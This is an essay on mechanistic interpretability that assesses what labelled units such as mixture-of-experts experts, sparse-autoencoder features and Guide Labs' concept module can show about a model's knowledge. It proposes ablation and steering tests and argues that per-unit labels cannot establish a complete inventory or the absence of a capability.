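The result shows that some SAEs score higher on both stability and monosemanticity. Since stability is a property of a whole SAE, the result can't show that the more stable units within an SAE are more monosemantic. Part of the reason some SAEs score higher on both may be how many units each design allows to be active. For Gemma 2 2B, reducing that number from 50 to 20 in one design raised stability from 0.39 to 0.85, but lowered the share of variation that the SAE reconstructed from 89% to 80%. Scoring monosemanticity at several such settings of a single design would help test this explanation.

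### The smallest set of tests

Three experiments would be enough to settle whether one unit in one trained model is a single-concept module, provided the researcher fixes the label, the granularity and the range of text beforehand. The unit doesn't have to reappear across training runs, because that is evidence about whether other models would have the same unit.

To test expert 73,329, the researcher would first draw 200 of its firings at random from ordinary text, and 200 mentions of U.S. states in varied wordings and several languages. If all 200 firings concern U.S. states, the true share of false alarms is probably below 1.5%. The share of the 200 mentions on which the expert fires estimates how much of the concept it covers.

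The next experiment would replace the expert's output with its average and measure how much worse the model's predictions become on new text about states, and on text about anything else that activated the expert. The same test on matched experts that run on the same tokens would provide a comparison. Reporting the damage separately for Virginia, Iowa and other states would help show whether splitting the expert would explain more. If the damage is small, the researcher should check whether other parts of the model compensate before concluding that the expert doesn't matter.

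Finally, the researcher would activate the expert at a strength it reaches naturally, on text that doesn't mention a state, and check whether the model's predictions change in the way the label implies.

The same procedure should pass a planted module and reject a decoy that holds two subjects. If it does, and expert 73,329 passes all three experiments, the expert is a single-concept module for U.S. states on that range of text. If the expert is accurate when it fires but misses most mentions of states, and removing it does little harm even after a search for backups, it is more likely one contributor to a distributed representation. If it fires on nearly all the mentions but neither intervention has an effect, it detects states but has no visible effect on what the model does with them.

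## What labelled units can and cannot support as a transparency claim

An expert that passed all three of those experiments would justify a claim about one unit on one range of text, but "Transparent LLMs" is a claim about a whole model. The table lists claims that people might base on labelled units, from weakest to strongest. X and Y stand for concepts or areas of knowledge.

| Claim | What it requires |
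|---|---|
| This unit responds to X on this data | Random samples of the unit's firings and of mentions of X, at a stated grain |
| This unit drives outputs about X | Switching the unit off or on changes those outputs more than doing the same to matched units |
| Knowledge of X sits in these units | The rest of the model cannot supply the knowledge, however the question is worded and even after retraining on other facts about X |
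| These units are an inventory of what the model has learned | Everything the model has learned has a labelled unit |
| The model has not learned Y | The inventory is complete, its labels would reveal Y, and the model cannot work Y out from other things it knows |

A stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. For example, an expert could drive outputs about capitals without responding to capitals, if it responds to the names of countries and makes the names of their capitals more likely.

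Experiments on a unit can show what it responds to and what effects it has. Locating knowledge also takes experiments on the rest of the model. The claims about an inventory and about absence depend on whether the list of labelled units leaves out anything the model has learned.

### Why good units do not add up to a complete list

No test of single units, however strict, can establish that a list of unit labels is complete. If every unit in a model stood for one concept and had a correct label, deleting the entry for sulphur compounds from the list would leave the model unchanged. The remaining labels would all still be correct, and their units would still pass any test of a single unit, but the list would be incomplete.

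Testing a random sample doesn't help much either. Monet has six grids of experts with 1,572,864 positions in total. If a researcher tested 1,000 of them at random and every one passed, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.3%. That would be strong evidence that most of Monet's experts are monosemantic, but as many as about 4,700 positions could still fail, and knowledge of nerve agents could be in any of those.

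Zhang and Wang argue that monosemanticity was never enough to define a good decomposition, because it describes one unit at a time. They start from what people want the units for, which is to explain a model's outputs in terms a person can understand. From this they derive five requirements on a whole set of units, relative to a set of concepts:

- Non-redundancy: no two units stand for the same concept.
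- Completeness: every concept has a unit.
- Monosemanticity: no unit stands for more than one concept.
- No dead units: every unit stands for something.
- Sparsity: only a few units are active on any one input.

Apart from sparsity, these requirements amount to a one-to-one match between concepts and units. Sparsity is required because readers couldn't use an explanation that listed a thousand active units, even if every label were perfect. Zhang and Wang regard the five requirements as necessary for causal explanations but not sufficient, because later layers may not use a unit that meets all of them.

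One measure of completeness is how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the model's activations. Monet's experts would get a perfect score on this measure because each layer's output is exactly the sum of its experts' outputs. But they would get the same score if every expert mixed ten concepts, and so would the neurons of any ordinary model. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an inventory of the model's concepts includes all of them.

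### What an average score hides

Researchers usually score a set of units by averaging over them, with every unit counting equally. Zhang and Wang object that some units do far more of the work than others. They define the dominance of unit $i$ on an input $x$ as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and average this over many inputs. They studied SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 units. In the median SAE, the ten units that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%.

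Suppose an SAE has 10,000 units, of which ten mix several concepts and the other 9,990 are perfect. The average score would be 99.9%. But those ten units, whose labels are misleading, could still supply 30% of the activation on a typical input.

To test whether dominant units are worse, Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each unit from texts that activated it strongly. A language model then used the description to rank three new texts, which had activated the unit weakly, moderately and strongly. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. They sampled more than 28,000 units from over 600 SAEs. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of units and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The dominant units scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs.

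The gap is small on average and varies with the design of the SAE. It was 5.9 percentage points for one design, 5.1 for another, and not significant for two others. It persisted when Zhang and Wang compared units that fire about equally often. But a unit may be hard to describe even if it doesn't mix concepts. Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where they could check directly whether each unit fired for only one concept. The dominant units did worse on that check too, which is better evidence that they mix concepts more.

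Dominant units were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two units as redundant if their output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, units in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active unit.

In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, for example, unit 41902 fires on "the" and unit 46571 on possessives such as "whose". In the sample they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang added each unit's output direction to the model where both units were off. Both additions raised the score of the token "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). Even if labels described perfectly when each unit fires, a reader would count two concepts although the units have nearly the same effect on the model.

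Zhang and Wang tested only SAEs. The same check would be easy to run on experts, using the size of each expert's output in place of the SAE unit's activation.

### How much of Monet its experts cover

Based on the configuration that Park and colleagues published, experts make up about 831 million of the 1,465 million parameters in the 1.4-billion-parameter version of the model, with 34.6 million in each of its 24 layers.

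| Part of the model | Parameters (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 831 | 57% |
| Attention layers | 403 | 27% |
| Input and output embeddings | 131 | 9% |
| Routers | 101 | 7% |

The attention figure assumes the usual four square matrices per layer. The router figure is inferred from how much the model grew when Park and colleagues gave every layer its own router. The embeddings are the remainder. By the same calculation, the experts make up about 56% of the smallest Monet model and 60% of the largest.

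Parameter counts are a crude measure, because nobody knows how much knowledge a parameter holds in each part of the model. Still, 43% of the parameters is too large a share to leave out of an inventory of what the model has learned. The embeddings encode a good deal about each word before any expert processes it, and the attention layers determine which earlier words can influence the current one.

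Many of the experts have no label either, since only 32% of the positions qualified for one of the 14 domains. Park and colleagues say they have demonstrated their descriptions of single experts only with qualitative examples, and they leave a systematic evaluation to future work. Labelling every expert may be impossible even in principle, because Ternovtsii and Bilak found a clear specialism in only about 15% of their much simpler experts.

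Each part in Monet belongs to 512 composed experts, and some of those may have a label while others don't. Multiplying 57% by 32% therefore doesn't show that labels cover 18% of Monet's parameters.

Some knowledge has no unit of its own because the model works it out when asked. If 1,000 experts each hold one person's year of birth and a few others compare numbers, the model can say who is older for any of 499,500 pairs of people, but no unit stands for any of those answers. Whether such a model has "learned" that Marie Curie was older than Albert Einstein depends partly on how "learned" is defined. Safety, though, usually depends on what somebody could get out of the model, whether the model stored the answer or worked it out.

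Researchers can test whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject by comparing how quickly it learns the subject with how quickly a model that never saw the subject does, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. This needs no labels and supports a claim of absence better than searching a list of them, but researchers have to think of each subject in advance and test it separately.

### Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

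Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A model is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Perfect labels would make Monet's feed-forward layers more decomposable, but nobody could simulate them even then.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing the algorithm a system follows as a whole, knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run. A log of the labelled experts that acted on one prompt would help show what happened in that run, but it would not reveal the algorithm because it leaves out how each expert's output affects later experts.

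Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight of a network exactly and can change any of them at will, but "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". Labelled experts are larger than weights and mean more to a reader, but someone could still know them all without understanding the model.

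They define an explanation as faithful to a model, on a given range of data, to the extent that it predicts the model's intermediate activations at each layer. A list of labelled experts cannot be scored by this standard, because nobody can predict the next layer's activations from the label "U.S. states". Scoring it would require a description of what each expert writes and how later layers respond to it. The score would apply only to the range of data on which it was measured.

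*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* distinguishes a vehicle, which is the internal component that carries information, from its content, which is what the component represents. In Monet, expert 73,329 is a vehicle, and U.S. states are its supposed content. Numbering the experts gives a complete list of Monet's vehicles, but an inventory of what the model has learned would have to list their contents, which depend partly on how the rest of the model uses each vehicle.

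The paper also argues that a network has no single true decomposition, and that the best level of description depends on what researchers want to explain, predict or control. If so, a list of labelled units could be complete enough for removing swear words from a model's output but far too incomplete for ruling out deception.

Transparency has a different meaning again in law. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, data and energy use, and to give it to regulators on request. Providers must also give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the content used in training. None of these duties covers what a model's internal units represent. A company could therefore comply with a model that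 nobody can interpret, and labelling every expert would not by itself satisfy any of the duties.

### The case for imperfect labels

Labels can be incomplete and still be useful for many purposes. Suppose ten of OLMoE's 1,024 experts influence what the model says about drug doses, and an auditor wants to find them. The labels suggest 50 experts, and eight of those are right. The labels are poor descriptions, because 84% of the suggestions are wrong, but the auditor can find eight of the ten experts by running ablations on 50 instead of 1,024.

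The auditor spends some time on the 42 wrong suggestions but can identify them through ablation. The two missing experts matter only if the auditor claims to have found every expert involved. Labels are therefore much more useful for finding things in a model than for ruling things out. A well-tested unit can also serve as an alarm while the model is running, as long as nobody treats the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

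*The Expert Strikes Back* describes labels as "tentative summaries" that researchers should check with ablations and on unfamiliar kinds of text, and it warns against treating interpretability alone as a guarantee of safety. A short label can hide that an expert behaves differently with other prompts or in combination with other experts. The paper claims only that experts are monosemantic enough to label usefully, which could make large models easier to audit and debug.

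That is a modest claim, and the evidence supports much of it. The paper's speculation that future models with sparser routing may be "inherently transparent by design" is less cautious. Even if sparser routing made every expert's label accurate, the attention layers would still be unexplained.

Accurate labels can also be misused. *The Expert Strikes Back* notes that locating a behaviour in particular experts could help an attacker switch off a model's safety behaviour or extract a capability.

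### Guide Labs and the claim to trace any token

Guide Labs makes a much bolder claim in its announcement *Steerling-8B* (2026). The company describes its 8-billion-parameter language model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

Steerling-8B does not rely on experts. Its builders placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the matrix that scores the possible tokens. The module splits the final hidden state $h$ into three parts:

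$$h = k + u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k$ is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 known concepts, which had labels before training. $u$ is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without predefined labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The token scores depend linearly on $h$, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to each token's score.

Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to the scores on new text came from $k$ and $u$, and that removing $\varepsilon$ had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than Park and colleagues offer for Monet, because it includes a figure for coverage and the design guarantees that the concepts affect the output.

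The argument depends mostly on the 84% figure, because the equation holds whatever the concepts mean. The leftover part, $\varepsilon$, is defined as $h - k - u$, so even random directions would satisfy the equation, with a large $\varepsilon$. The 84% also includes the discovered concepts, which had no labels when training began, so it doesn't show how much of a typical prediction comes from concepts with labels that people chose or checked.

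Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, calculates such shares from the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs, which can also mislead. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the leftover part, $\varepsilon$, adds 1. The concepts then account for 10/11, or 91%, even though their contributions cancel and the whole net score comes from $\varepsilon$. The small effect of removing $\varepsilon$ suggests that such cases are not typical, but reporting the two effects together for each benchmark would be more informative than the percentage.

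The concept module contains only about 4% of the model's parameters. The transformer layers that produce $h$ are as opaque as in any other model, so the labels can show which concepts pushed the output towards a word but not why the model activated those concepts. Guide Labs acknowledges this in the technical report, where it promises answers to specified kinds of question and explicitly does not claim that people can understand the entire model. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a Guide Labs post for a wider audience, describes a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This overstates the design because predictions can also draw on the leftover part and on discovered concepts that may not make sense to anyone.

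The claims about training data differ in the same way. The announcement refers to training data that "drove" an output, and Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) to documents that "shaped" it. According to the technical report, however, the method retrieves passages whose representations in the model resemble the output's, and the company does not claim that these passages influenced the output. A passage could closely resemble the output even if leaving it out of training would not have changed the output.

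The concepts' contributions are part of the token scores, which answers an objection in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The technical report describes a related problem that is harder to dismiss, which it calls concept leakage. In its example, the variable for "sports" might also carry information about gender. The calculated contribution would then be correct, but the label would describe only part of what the variable represents.

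Guide Labs tested its labels by showing people the words most typical of a concept and asking them to rate how well different names fitted, without telling them where the names came from. Over 34 concepts, the automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. This is good evidence that the labels name topics people recognise, at least for the concepts sampled. But the typical words came from the training text, so the test could not detect leakage inside the model.

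The list of known concepts is also a poor basis for saying what the model has *not* learned. The company built the list before training by grouping millions of tags that a language model had attached to samples of text. It threw out about 17,000 of the 80,000 groups because they were not coherent enough, and later merged many of the rest. A topic missing from the list may still be in the training text, and the model may have learned it as a discovered concept or without a concept dedicated to it.

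Steerling-8B therefore supports claims that particular concepts drive particular outputs. In *Alignment Without Retraining*, Guide Labs describes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them without retraining the model. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives evidence that the labelled concepts cover everything the model has learned.

### What a well-reported claim would state

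A claim about a labelled unit should specify the unit, the grain, the data, the coverage, the causal test and the failures. The table lists these six items for expert 73,329.

| Item | What to report | What Park and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The exact component and its layer | A position in the second group of layers, which stands for four composed experts |
| Grain | What counts as one concept | "U.S. states", with no test of whether the expert treats states differently |
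| Data | The source of the text and how the researchers chose examples | Ten tokens from a collection of web text, sorted by routing weight |
| Coverage | The share of all mentions of states on which the expert fires | Not reported |
| Causal test | The effect of switching the expert off and on, compared with matched experts | None for this expert alone |
| Failures | False alarms, misses and effects on other concepts | None |

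The gaps are understandable in a paper that introduces a new architecture and uses this expert as an illustration, but they would matter a great deal if a developer cited the expert as evidence that a model is safe.

Researchers who make a claim about a whole set of units should also state how many units they tried to label and how many labels failed, because good examples alone don't show the failure rate. They should give separate scores for the units that contribute most to the model's output, and report what share of the model lies outside the labelled units. If they claim that the model lacks some piece of knowledge, they should also describe their other attempts to elicit it.
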